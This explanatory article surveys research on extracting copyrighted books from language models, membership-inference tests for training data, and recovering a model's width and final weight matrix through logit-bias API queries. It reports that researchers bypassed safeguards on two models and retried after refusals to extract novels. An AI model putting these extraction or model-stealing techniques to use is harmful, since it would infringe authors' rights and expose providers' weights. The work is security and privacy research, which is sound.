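Suppose a book has 80,000 words and the program ends up with blocks of 1,200, 3,400 and 90 words. It drops the 90-word block, so recall is 4,600 / 80,000, or 5.75 percent. If that block had been within ten words of another block, with a gap of similar length in both texts, the program would have joined the two blocks and recall would have been 4,690 / 80,000, or 5.86 percent. The unmatched words in the gap do not count.

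Recall can undercount extraction because it misses passages that the model produces out of order. It also ignores any text the model adds. Claude's output for *The Great Gatsby* had a recall of 97.5 percent, but it also repeated long stretches of the novel. Futurism's *Researchers Just Found Something That Could Shake the AI Industry* reported the recall figures as accuracy rates, which is misleading because a model that wrote out a whole book and then added as much invented text would still have a recall of 100 percent.

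For the first *Harry Potter* book, the best runs gave these results. The cost covers only the second phase.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block | Requests to continue | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 |

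Claude also reproduced at least 94 percent of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, but most runs recovered 10 percent of a book or less. Extraction of Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War* failed in the first phase on all four models. A low percentage of a long book can still be a lot of text. Grok 3's recall for *A Game of Thrones* was 1.3 percent, or about 3,700 words.

Ahmed and colleagues decline to rank the models on these results because they tuned the settings separately for each model, bypassed safeguards on only two, and mostly reported the run that extracted the most. The procedure also affected how much they extracted from GPT-4.1. In the main experiments, the model always refused to continue after the first chapter. When the researchers started again at each chapter and retried after refusals, they extracted more, though they also had to supply more of the book. The 4.0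 percent therefore reflects the model's refusals as well as what it had memorized.

The result shows that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's weights held nearly all of the novel's text and that the safeguards did not stop the model from outputting it. Extraction cost about $120 and produced a flawed copy, so it is not a practical way to get a novel cheaply. The result applies to models from 2025. Providers can change the training data, training method and filters with each new model, so the successors on sale in late 2026 may reveal more or less.

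### What the providers did and said

The researchers notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on September 9, 2025, and all except xAI acknowledged the notice. On November 29, the researchers noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available on Anthropic's chat page, but they do not say that their findings were the reason. When the 90-day waiting period ended on December 9, the procedure still worked on some systems.

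In 2023, according to Futurism, Google told the US Copyright Office that the model contains no copy of the training data, and OpenAI said that its models do not store copies of the information they learn from. These statements are hard to reconcile with a model generating a near-complete novel from part of its opening, unless "copy" means a separate file that someone could find among the weights. The legal meaning is unsettled, and Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect US courts to find a copy in a model only if extracting the work is straightforward.

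In the lawsuit brought by the *New York Times*, OpenAI's lawyers have also argued that "normal people do not use OpenAI's products in this way." *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) summarizes some evidence on this point from the court filings of September 2026. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 cases of verbatim reproduction, a rate of 0.00012 percent. The publishers' experts found rates that were as low or lower. The longest passages had 29 and 43 words, close to the minimum of about 38 words that researchers usually require to count a passage as extraction.

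So ordinary users very rarely receive copied news articles. This is weak evidence of what the weights contain, because presumably only a tiny fraction of those conversations concerned the articles at issue. The publishers' experts also sent more than 250 million adversarial prompts to non-public models and API-only configurations. According to Rijo, they obtained parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the works, and on average less than 4.4 percent of each. This is strong evidence that the book results do not carry over to text in general.

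### From a long match to the training data

None of the experiments on commercial models could check the output against the real training data, so researchers had to infer that an extracted passage was in that data. They make this inference when a model outputs a long passage from a book and the passage was in neither the prompt nor anything the system had looked up. A model that had never trained on the passage would have had almost no chance of writing it.

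This argument can fail at the second step when a chat product searches the web. Rijo describes CNN's May 2026 complaint against the AI search company Perplexity, whose browser assistant allegedly reproduced text from a paywalled article. If the assistant fetched the article, the output is not evidence that any model trained on it.

The third step depends on length. If a model had never seen a certain book but imitated its author well enough to guess each next token correctly half the time, it would write a given run of five words (about seven tokens) with a probability of 1 in 128. The probability falls to about 1 in 10¹⁵ for 50 tokens, and to about 1 in 10⁴⁰ for the 100 words (about 133 tokens) that Ahmed and colleagues require. Coincidence can therefore explain a five-word match, especially over many attempts, but not a 100-word match.

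A 2026 dispute concerned this point. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) used fine-tuning, in which a customer trains an existing model further on their own examples. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on some books and tested them on 81 others. For each excerpt of a test book, they gave the model a plot summary and had it write the scene 100 times in the author's style. By their measure, the models reproduced as much as 85 to 90 percent of a book.

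Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that this measure is invalid. It counts any run of five or more words that occurs anywhere in the book, and it pools matches from generated text totaling about 100 times the book's length. The summaries also supply names, events and sometimes exact phrases, which a capable model can reassemble into a match. The measure excludes only runs of five words that appear unbroken in the prompt, and the study that used it had no control on books published after the models' training.

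One of the paper's own comparisons suggests that such a control might have scored quite high. After fine-tuning on synthetic stories, GPT-4o scored 19.4 percent on *The Handmaid's Tale*, although its longest verbatim run was just 18 words. Across the study, 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model scored between 20 and 51 percent without any run of more than 20 words from the excerpt in question. GPT-4o may well have trained on Atwood's novel, so these figures are not clean estimates of false positives. Cooper, a co-author of the study by Ahmed and colleagues, also has a competing measure to defend, but the objection to five-word matches is still valid.

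Cooper accepts the paper's longest runs, which reach about 460 words, as genuine extraction, and considers it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal large amounts of memorized text. It remains unclear how much of each book the models had memorized. The experiments also differed greatly from ordinary use. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o outputs alone cost about $11,500, and fine-tuning had made the models different from the ones the public uses.

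Ahmed and colleagues ran a control with a book too new for the models to have seen. HarperCollins published Gareth Brown's novel *The Society of Unknowable Objects* on July 31, 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models, and none of them got through the first phase with it. This result is consistent with the argument but adds little support, because one book cannot establish a false-positive rate, and the second phase never ran, so the control did not test the recall measure. An author also cannot learn from a failure whether the models trained on or memorized her book. *The Duchess War*, which dates from 2012 and is in the pirated Books3 collection, failed in the same way. The models may not have trained on it, may not have memorized it, or may have memorized it in a form that this procedure could not reach.

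### Widely quoted books

The argument shows that the words of a passage were in the training data, but not that the book itself was. The distinction matters little for an obscure novel, because its text is unlikely to exist anywhere else. But if the book is famous, the model may have learned the words from other sources, such as reviews, quotation pages or free sample chapters, as with the Shakespeare sonnet.

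All the *Harry Potter* text extracted from GPT-4.1 came from the first chapter. The longest block had 821 words, far too many for coincidence, so the model must have trained on this text. A sample chapter posted online would explain the result just as well as a copy of the book, so the 4.0 percent extracted does not show that OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 on the whole novel.

Excerpts are a much less plausible explanation for Claude's 95.8 percent. Readers quote favorite lines and dramatic scenes but seldom the passages between them. Even if scattered quotations covered the whole book, the model would have had to learn the order of thousands of them. The training data far more likely included a complete or nearly complete text. Ahmed and colleagues likewise claim membership only for the passages they extracted, except for the four books they obtained almost whole from Claude.

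Even extracting an entire book from a model does not show which copy the provider trained on. *Frankenstein* is free on many websites, and a pirated copy of *1984* has the same words as a purchased one. Identifying the source requires other evidence, such as a company's records. Phonandroid's *OpenAI aurait renommé ses fichiers de livres piratés pour effacer leurs traces* reported in September 2026 that, in a group of lawsuits over 194 titles, authors allege that OpenAI downloaded books from Library Genesis, a pirate library, and trained models on them. The judge had not yet ruled on the claim. OpenAI argued that its use of the books was fair and that ChatGPT very rarely reproduces passages from them.

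## Membership inference as a statistical test

An author who cannot extract her book from a model may still want to know whether the model trained on it. Membership inference can address that question even if the model never produces the text, because the tester needs only the probabilities the model assigns to it.

Membership inference predates chatbots. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tested it on classifiers trained through commercial services such as Google's and Amazon's. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, where just knowing that someone's record is included is sensitive.

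In statistical terms, the tester chooses between two hypotheses. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, define them by imagining a developer who has collected a dataset *D* that includes the text *x*, and who flips a coin to decide whether to remove *x* before training:

*H₀: the developer trained the model on D without x*

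*H₁: the developer trained the model on D with x*

The tester computes a score *T* from the model *f* and the text, and calls the text a member if the score reaches a threshold *τ*. Two probabilities describe the test:

*false-positive rate = Pr[T(f, x) ≥ τ | H₀]*

*true-positive rate = Pr[T(f, x) ≥ τ | H₁]*

Both rates are probabilities over training runs. The false-positive rate is the share of models trained without *x* for which the tester still calls *x* a member.

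### From raw loss to LiRA

The simplest score is the model's loss on the text, which is the average negative log-probability of its tokens (the logarithm of perplexity). Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so a low loss counts as evidence of membership. But texts also differ in how predictable they are. A form letter outside the training set can easily have a lower loss than a physics paper in it. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason loss tests produce so many false positives.

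Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of the least likely tokens in a text, for example the lowest 20 percent. Unseen text usually contains a few tokens that the model gives a very low probability, such as a rare surname, and training on the text should raise those probabilities most noticeably. The score still depends on how hard the text is to predict, since a text without rare words will score high whether or not the model trained on it.

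A better way to allow for difficulty is to compare the model with a reference model that did not train on the text:

*ratio score = loss of the reference on x − loss of the target on x*

The target and reference models both predict a form letter easily, so most of its predictability cancels out of the score. The ideal reference would be the same model trained on the same data without *x*. With any other reference, other differences between the models also affect the score. If the target trained on more physics than the reference did, every physics paper will look slightly more like a member.

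The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and other colleagues published in 2022, uses many reference models. The attacker takes a large pool of texts and trains each reference on a random half of it. Any given text is then in the training data of about half the references, and the same references serve for every text in the pool. For a text *x*, the attacker fits one distribution to the losses of the references that trained on it and another to the losses of those that did not. If *s* is the target's loss on *x*, the score is

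*Λ(x) = p_in(s) / p_out(s)*

Suppose the losses of the reference models that trained on *x* average 2.9 and those of the others average 3.0, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the target's loss is 2.85, *Λ* is about 2.7, so this loss is 2.7 times as likely if the target trained on *x*, which is mild evidence that it did. If the standard deviation were 0.02 and the averages were unchanged, the same loss would be overwhelming evidence.

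The reference models have to imitate the target's design, training procedure and data. For a large commercial target, this would mean training dozens of models of comparable size, which hardly anyone but the developer's competitors could afford. All the scores also require the log-probability of every token in the text, which open-weight models provide but many commercial services do not. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) lists GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude as returning no probabilities.

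### Grading a membership test

Researchers often summarize a test by its AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

The AUC covers every threshold, including ones that would flag half of all non-members and so couldn't be used to accuse a company. Two tests with the same AUC can also differ greatly at the thresholds that matter. One test might score 10 percent of members above every non-member and fail to distinguish the rest. Its AUC is 0.55, and it catches about 11 percent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Another test might produce normally distributed scores, with every member's score raised by the same small amount. With the same AUC of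 0.55, it catches only 1.6 percent of members at that false-positive rate. Researchers who care about individual accusations therefore report the true-positive rate at a fixed low false-positive rate, usually 1 or 0.1 percent.

Even a low false-positive rate does not determine how often an accusation is right, because that also depends on how many of the candidates are members. If *π* is the share of members among the candidates, and TPR and FPR are the two rates,

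*share of accusations that are right = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)*

If a test catches 10 percent of members at a 1 percent false-positive rate, the share of flagged texts that are members depends on how many members are in the set being tested. If 500 of 1,000 texts are members, the test correctly flags 50 and wrongly flags 5, so 91 percent of the flagged texts are members. If only 10 are members, it flags one of them and about 10 non-members, so only 9 percent of the flagged texts are members. An author who has other grounds for suspicion is closer to the first case, while someone who screens a whole library for possible infringement may be closer to the second.

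### LiRA on thousands of models

For years, researchers ran strong attacks on small models but used weak ones on large models. When an attack on a language model failed, they could not tell whether the attack was too weak or the model retained little evidence of individual texts. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues ran LiRA at a much larger scale in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025). They trained more than 4,000 models with the GPT-2 design, ranging from 10 million to 1 billion weights, on parts of C4, a public web collection. The reference models trained on over 20 billion tokens.

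The attack did better than chance but never reached an AUC of 0.7 under practical conditions, where each model made one pass over the data and trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computation efficiently. The AUC was 0.592 for the smallest model, 0.699 for one with 85 million weights, and 0.553 for the largest. More reference models would hardly have helped, since doubling their number from 256 to 512 raised the AUC by 0.2 percent for a model with 140 million weights.

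Training on the same data more than once made the attack more successful. Hayes and colleagues trained two 44-million-weight models with the same amount of computation, one for a single pass over the full dataset and the other for two passes over half of it. The attack's AUC was 0.620 on the single-pass model and 0.744 on the two-pass model. With the 140-million-weight model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. Larger models were also more vulnerable when the amount of data stayed fixed. In the main experiment, the amount of data grew with the model, which may be why size showed no consistent effect there.

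The AUC also did not show how unstable individual decisions were. The researchers trained 127 copies of a 302-million-weight model on exactly the same texts, changing only the random seed that set the order of the texts. The AUC was stable at about 0.75, but at a false-positive rate of 2 percent, LiRA's decisions on 18.4 percent of the members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips across the copies. Whether LiRA correctly identifies a member can therefore depend on where the text fell in the training order, and a tester with access to only one model would not know that it did.

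These figures come from conditions that favored the attacker, who knew the training procedure and trained the reference models on data from the same source as the target's. Hayes and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for attacks that use less compute in the same setting. Commercial models are far larger than the models tested, and nobody has run LiRA at that scale.

### A coin flip for each pair of documents

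In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (October 2026), Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues instead measured how one document affects a model during a real developer's training run. They used OLMo 2 1B, a model with a billion weights whose maker, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its data, code and training order. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of its initial training with some of the text replaced.

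The replacements came from 7,814 pairs of documents. The two documents in a pair were of the same type, similar in length and about equally predictable to the model beforehand. A coin flip determined which one went into the training data. The institute's own run used the same data in the same order apart from the replacements, so it showed what the model would have been like without them. This design is very close to the coin flip that Zhang and colleagues imagine, except that the researchers inserted all the documents together.

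The main results concern 4,832 pairs that the model had not seen before, with one document of each pair inserted once. Training on a document raised the average probability of its tokens by about 2.2 percent relative to its partner, and the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4 percent of pairs. The effect is beyond doubt on average, but most scores recovered little of it:

| Score | Reference model required | AUC |
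|---|---|---|
| Loss | None | 0.519 |
| Min-K% | None | 0.527 |
| Ratio | Published version from before this training stage | 0.603 |
| Ratio | Model trained on the original data in another order | 0.745 |
| Ratio | The institute's run with the same order | 0.767 |

No outsider would have the last of these for a commercial model. Even with it, the ratio score identified only 3.8 percent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. If half the candidates were members, 79 percent of those flagged would be members. If only 0.2 percent of candidates were members, which is roughly the share of the training stream that the researchers replaced, 0.8 percent of those flagged would be.

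Adjusting the test to the document helped considerably. When the researchers divided each score by an estimate of its noise and set a separate threshold for each type of document, the test identified 31.4 percent of members. With separate thresholds and the plain ratio, it identified 52 percent of members among posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, which are short and formulaic, but only 5.5 percent among scientific preprints. Setting these thresholds requires known non-members of each document type. The researchers also added these analyses after fixing their original plan.

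Banaei and colleagues also used the institute's full program to train both versions of the model as assistants. About 89 percent of the average effect remained, though the AUC fell to 0.697. Assistant training therefore does not remove the evidence, but it makes individual documents somewhat harder to identify.

### Why one exposure leaves a weak trace

The OLMo 2 run updated the model's weights 23,852 times, using 512 chunks of 4,096 tokens for each update. A document that fills one chunk contributes 1/512 of one update. Most of what the model learns from that update, such as the vocabulary of a scientific field, also helps with other texts, so it is weak evidence of which texts the model trained on.

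Later adjustments overwrite much of the trace. The researchers scored the documents at 24 points during the run and found that each document's advantage jumped after its insertion and then decayed. Documents from the first 4,000 adjustments kept at most 21 percent of their peak advantage by the end. But early documents ended up about as detectable as late ones, because adjustments are larger at the beginning of this stage and produce a higher peak. Hayes and colleagues, by contrast, found that texts from late in training were generally easier to detect. The schedule for shrinking the adjustments may explain the difference.

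A tester must also distinguish the trace from the effect of training on related texts. Preprints that the researchers never inserted also became more probable because the model had trained on other preprints. Their log-probability rose by an average of 0.042 per token, and training on the preprint itself added another 0.023. Without comparable preprints for calibration, a tester would mistake the 0.042 rise for evidence of membership.

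The test detects a text more easily when the training data repeats it. At a 1 percent false positive rate, it detected 6 percent of the preprints inserted once, 14 percent of those inserted twice, 41 percent of those inserted four times and 79 percent of those inserted eight times. These figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs for each number of repeats above one, but they suggest that a novel with copies on many websites is easier to detect than a manuscript that the developer collected once.

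### The unknown false-positive rate

To convince a judge that a company trained a model on her book, an author has to show that her test has a low false-positive rate, meaning it rarely flags models that were not trained on the book. Zhang and colleagues argue that she cannot show this for a commercial model. To measure the rate directly, she would have to train similar models without the book and count how many the test flags. She does not know what else was in the training data or how the company trained the model, and she could not afford to train a large model repeatedly.

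Testers usually keep one model and vary the text. They run the test on documents the model cannot have seen, such as articles from after its training cutoff, and report how many the test flags. Zhang and colleagues object that this measures a different quantity. Suppose half of all models trained without a certain article had a low loss on it by chance, while every model had a high loss on the comparison articles. The measured false-positive rate would be zero, but the real rate for that article would be 50 percent.

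That case may be rare in practice. In the experiment with 127 copies, only about 0.03 percent of non-members received verdicts that resembled coin flips at a 2 percent false-positive rate. The experiment used one small model and well-matched references, so it does not settle the objection for a particular book and a commercial model. But it does suggest the choice of comparison texts is the more serious problem.

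Newer articles mention newer events and may differ from older ones in topic or style, so the model can treat the two groups differently even if it trained on neither. The same flaw affects several published benchmarks for membership tests. One remedy is to compare texts from just before and just after the training cutoff, but this works only for texts from that period. Zhang and colleagues add that developers sometimes include data from after the official cutoff, and may have collected some sources long before it. If a company last copied a newspaper's website a year before the cutoff, an article published in the month before the cutoff would not be a member, even though the company trained on the newspaper.

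None of this affects developers who test their own models, because they can train with and without chosen texts. Zhang and colleagues also accept using membership tests to sort candidates in an extraction attack, where a researcher verifies each match afterwards.

### Whole collections

Dataset inference tests whether a model was trained on a collection of documents by pooling the scores of all of them, since evidence that is too weak for one document can be strong for many. In the OLMo 2 experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting training, with a 5 percent chance of a false positive. Reaching the same rates took 14 pairs when the reference was the model trained in another order, and 87 when it was the published earlier version.

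Averaging removes random noise but not a systematic difference between the collection and the comparison texts. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 preprints with StackExchange posts, using a model that had trained on neither. The test wrongly identified the preprints as members in more than 99.9 percent of trials, and a larger collection would only have strengthened the false result.

Maini and colleagues proposed in 2024 that authors use their unpublished drafts as the comparison. If a model has a much lower loss on a newspaper's final articles than on earlier drafts of the same articles, it probably trained on the published versions. Zhang and colleagues reply that final versions differ systematically from drafts, and that publishing a text changes what other people write. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with "Harry Potter" and "Leo Osborne" equally likely. A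 model trained on Wikipedia but none of her books would still have a lower loss on the "Harry Potter" version, because it has learned the name from articles about the books.

A publisher could test whether a model trained on its articles by preparing them in matched pairs, publishing one of each pair at random and keeping the other secret. If the published articles had no influence on the model's training, each would have an even chance of getting a higher membership score than its partner. With 13 pairs, the published articles would score higher in at least 11 only 1.1 percent of the time. This calculation does not require retraining the model or knowing how it was trained. Random selection also makes the published and unpublished articles comparable on average. But other sites may quote the published articles, so a positive result might show only that the model trained on the quotations.

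### Planted strings

Zhang and colleagues recommend planting text that nobody will quote. A news site could add a random nine-digit number to each article, perhaps in a part of the page that readers don't see. Researchers call such a string a canary. To test a model, the publisher computes the loss on the real number and on all the other numbers it could have drawn, and ranks them from lowest to highest. If *X* is the set of possible strings and the publisher accuses the developer when the real one ranks among the first *k*, then

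*false-positive rate ≤ k / |X|*

For any given model, at most *k* of the possible strings can rank among the first *k*. If the model's training did not depend on which string the publisher drew, the chance that the publisher drew one of those is therefore at most *k* divided by the number of strings. With a billion possible strings, a rank within the first ten million gives a false-positive rate of at most 1 percent. The publisher can also compare the real string with 999 random alternatives. If the real string ranks first, the false-positive rate is at most 0.1 percent.

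The bound relies on the publisher's random draw, so it holds even though an outsider cannot repeat the developer's training. But a test with a low false-positive rate can still miss strings that were in the training data. A string that appeared there only once may affect the model too little to rank near the top, so the publisher might have to use the same one on many pages. The developer's software may also discard hidden text before training. Canaries cannot help an author whose book is already in circulation without one.

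Watermarks extend the idea to the wording of the text. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into two lists, and a language model writes or rewrites the text using words from one list slightly more often. A model trained on enough of this text tends to do the same, and a tester who has the key can detect this by counting words. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected training when as little as 5 percent of the training text was watermarked, but few authors or publishers supply that much of a commercial model's training data.

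The remaining route is verbatim extraction, which needs no preparation by the author. Zhang and colleagues treat it as a membership test whose false-positive rate is roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible outputs. Longer text has more plausible outputs, so a long match is strong evidence of membership, as in the book experiments. The estimate is only a rough guide because it assumes that all plausible outputs are about equally likely.

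### A near-duplicate of a training text

A local newspaper might reprint a news agency's story with a new headline and a few changed words. If a developer trains on the agency's version only, the local version is not a member by the strict definition. But nearly all of its wording was in the training data, so its loss will be low, and a membership test will probably flag it as a member.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests frequently mistake close neighbors of training examples for training examples. They conclude that the tests can identify a memorized group of similar examples, but cannot reliably identify which of them was in the training data. They also describe how a company accused in court could exploit this by showing that the accuser's test has a high false-positive rate on texts that closely resemble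 the company's training data, even if the rate on other texts is low.

The OLMo 2 study estimated how much of the effect of training on one version of a document carries over to another version. It inserted some preprints into the training data as text derived from the source files, then scored text taken from the PDFs. The PDF versions showed about 35 percent of the effect measured on the versions used in training. This estimate, from 271 pairs, is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 10 to 53 percent.

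Some researchers have responded by also counting a text as a member if the training data contains text with nearly the same meaning. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda et al., 2025) shows that the tests remain unreliable under this looser definition. Someone who can add suitable text to the training data can make a test misclassify a chosen document, and in the paper's experiments this made existing tests much less accurate than random guessing. The paper also derives a trade-off in which more accurate tests are less robust to such tampering.

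Whether the looser definition is appropriate depends on the purpose of the test. A novelist whose book entered the training data in a slightly different edition could reasonably say that the company had trained on her book. But if two hospital patients have nearly identical records and a model trained on only one of them, a test that flags both would wrongly identify the other patient as a study participant.

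### Membership without extraction

Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores for their 140-million-weight model, of which 713 were members, and computed the probability that the model would complete each one from its first 50 tokens. The highest probability for a 50-token ending was about 0.7 percent. For most of the texts, the probability was below 10⁻⁴³, so no realistic number of attempts would produce their endings. They found no correlation between success at membership inference and extraction. However, hardly any of the texts were extractable from this small model after a single training pass, so a correlation would have been hard to detect.

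Liu and colleagues offer a more general explanation. Let *p₀* be the probability of generating a passage without having trained on it and *p₁* the probability after training. Membership inference depends on the ratio *p₁ / p₀*, while extraction depends on *p₁* alone. If training raises the probability of an obscure paragraph from 10⁻⁶⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰, the ratio is ten billion, but the model will practically never generate the paragraph. A stock phrase whose probability rises from 0.30 to 0.33 appears in about a third of samples, but its ratio of 1.1 gives almost no evidence of membership.

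The distinction also limits what differential privacy can promise. Liu and colleagues use a known bound on the chance of recovering a training passage, which for *δ* = 0 is

*p₁ ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀)*

With *ε* = 1 and *p₀* = 10⁻²⁰, the bound is about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰, which rules out extraction in practice. With *p₀* = 0.4, the bound is 64 percent. The guarantee limits how much training on a record can raise the probability that the model produces it, but does not prevent the model from producing text that it would probably have produced anyway. This is harmless for a stock phrase, but if the text is a passage from a famous book that the model has also learned from other sources, the copyright owner may still object.

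Earlier studies disagreed about whether membership scores predict extraction, and Liu and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the choice of score. On a GPT-2 model they had trained further, raw loss and Min-K% correlated well with the probability of extraction. Scores that corrected for difficulty, using a reference model or file compression, correlated less. Raw loss reflects *p₁*, while the corrected scores approximate the ratio, so correcting for difficulty can make a score better at detecting membership but worse at predicting extraction. The 2020 attack on GPT-2 used both quantities, since its sampling favored text with a high *p₁* and its ranking then approximated the ratio.

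Liu and colleagues measure extraction risk directly. They define a service as (*l*, *b*)-inextractable if an attacker needs at least 2ᵇ queries on average to obtain any protected passage of *l* tokens. They estimate *b* from the rank of each correct token in the model's list of likely next tokens. A token ranked third has a probability of at most one third at any temperature, because two others are at least as likely. Multiplying these limits gives an upper bound on the passage's probability. If 45 of its 50 tokens rank first and 5 rank second, the bound is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, so *b* is 5.

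This is a worst case, in which the attacker chooses the best settings separately for each token. It also assumes that the original preceding text is the best prompt. Liu and colleagues support this assumption with an experiment in which prompts optimized using hundreds of times more queries barely outperformed 50 tokens of the original text, but they have not proved it for all prompts.

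## Recovering a model's weights from its outputs

Parameter recovery uses a model's outputs to learn about its weights rather than its training text. "Model stealing" can mean three results that differ greatly in difficulty: learning the model's width (the length *h* of its hidden state), learning some of its weights, and rebuilding the whole model. In a 2024 paper, Carlini and colleagues learned the width of five OpenAI models and the final weight matrix of at least two. No published attack has rebuilt a whole production language model.

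### Why logits reveal the width

The logits are given by *z = W · g(p)*, where the final matrix *W* has one row for each token in the vocabulary and *h* columns, *h* being the model's width. LLaMA 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so each list of 32,000 logits is computed from only 4,096 numbers. The logits therefore cannot vary freely, and an outsider who collects enough of these lists can work out the width.

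Suppose that a model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens. Each logit is the token's row of *W* multiplied by the hidden state, so "mat" gets 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 after prompt C:

| Token | Row of *W* | Prompt A, hidden state (1, 1) | Prompt B, hidden state (1, 0) | Prompt C, hidden state (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | (2, 1) | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| sofa | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| roof | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
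| floor | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The outsider sees only the logits in the last three columns. Each logit for prompt C is the sum of the corresponding logits for A and B, because C's hidden state is the sum of theirs. The logits for any other prompt would also be a combination of A's and B's, such as three times A minus B, because any pair of numbers is a combination of (1, 1) and (1, 0). Four unrelated logits would almost never fit this pattern, so the outsider can conclude that the hidden state has two numbers.

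In general, if *Q* is the matrix whose columns are the logits for *n* prompts, then

*rank(Q) ≤ h*

where the rank is the number of columns that are not combinations of the others. The two sides are equal if the prompts produce sufficiently varied hidden states and *W* has no redundant columns, which usually holds in practice.

The argument also works with log-probabilities, which differ from the logits by one constant per prompt. Subtracting each column's average from its entries removes that constant. In the toy example, the columns become (1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5), (1, 0, −1, 0) and (2.5, 0.5, −1.5, −1.5), and the third is still the sum of the other two.

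Real logits contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore use singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into separate patterns and gives the strength of each as a singular value. The three columns of toy logits have singular values of about 7.4, 1.0 and 0. Rounding would turn the zero into a tiny positive number. The width is the number of singular values before the sharpest drop.

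Pythia 1.4B, an open-weight model, has a width of 2,048. Each additional prompt added another substantial singular value until there were about 2,048, after which the number stopped growing. The method's estimate of width was exact or off by one for five of the six open-weight models tested. For the sixth, the smallest GPT-2, it gave 757 instead of 768. That model's hidden states use only 757 directions to any significant degree, so the attack had measured its effective width.

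### The matrix up to a transformation

The same decomposition gives an estimate of the final matrix, but it cannot determine that matrix uniquely. In the toy model, doubling the first number in every row of *W* and halving the first number in every hidden state leaves all the logits unchanged. The row for "mat" becomes (4, 1), C's hidden state becomes (1, 1), and the logit is still 5. The logits alone cannot show which version the developer trained. The same is true for any invertible *h*-by-*h* matrix *G*:

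*W · g(p) = (W · G) · (G⁻¹ · g(p))*

The decomposition *Q = U · Σ · Vᵀ*, with the singular values in *Σ*, gives *U · Σ = W · G* for some unknown matrix *G*. For LLaMA 7B, *G* has about 17 million entries and *W* has 131 million. Carlini and colleagues show that an attacker could in principle narrow *G* down to a rotation or reflection, which has about half as many free numbers, but they have no efficient way to do this. They also prove that nobody can recover *W* exactly from a standard transformer's logits, because the other layers can compensate for a rotation of the last one.

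To test the recovered matrix, the researchers found the transformation that brought it closest to the true one and measured the remaining difference. For the six open-weight models, the typical error per weight was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with about 0.02 for a randomly initialized matrix. The test requires the true weights, so an attacker could not run it on a model whose weights are secret.

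The logits can also reveal some details of a model's design. Many models rescale the hidden state just before the final matrix, using either LayerNorm or RMSNorm. LayerNorm, unlike RMSNorm, also subtracts the average, which removes one direction of variation. Carlini and colleagues detected the missing direction in the outputs of ada and babbage, two small OpenAI models, and inferred that they used LayerNorm.

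### When the interface hides most scores

The attack can work through an interface that returns only a few log-probabilities if it also accepts a logit bias, as some services did before March 2024. Adding a bias to a hidden token can bring it into the returned list, and subtracting the bias then gives the token's original logit relative to the others.

Applying a bias shifts the log-probabilities, because the probabilities must add up to one. The shift is the same for every token in the reply, so the difference between any two tokens doesn't change. An outsider can therefore set one reference token's logit to zero and measure every other token against it. If each reply shows five tokens, including the reference, each query gives four new logits.

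At this rate, scoring every token for a single prompt would take about 25,000 queries on a model with a 100,000-token vocabulary, and recovering the whole matrix requires thousands of prompts. Learning only the width takes fewer queries because it requires scores for only slightly more than *h* tokens.

Hiding all log-probabilities makes the attack take more queries but does not prevent it if the service still accepts a bias. A user can find the bias at which one token displaces another, as in the prompt-recovery work described earlier. Carlini and colleagues' best method of this kind took 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many as with five visible log-probabilities, and recovered the logits to 18 bits of precision instead of 23.

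### Results on OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues tested only models whose provider had given permission in advance, which meant five from OpenAI. Google's PaLM-2 had an interface with the same weakness, but they report no width or weights for it. They obtained these results on models available on January 1, 2024:

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final matrix |
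|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
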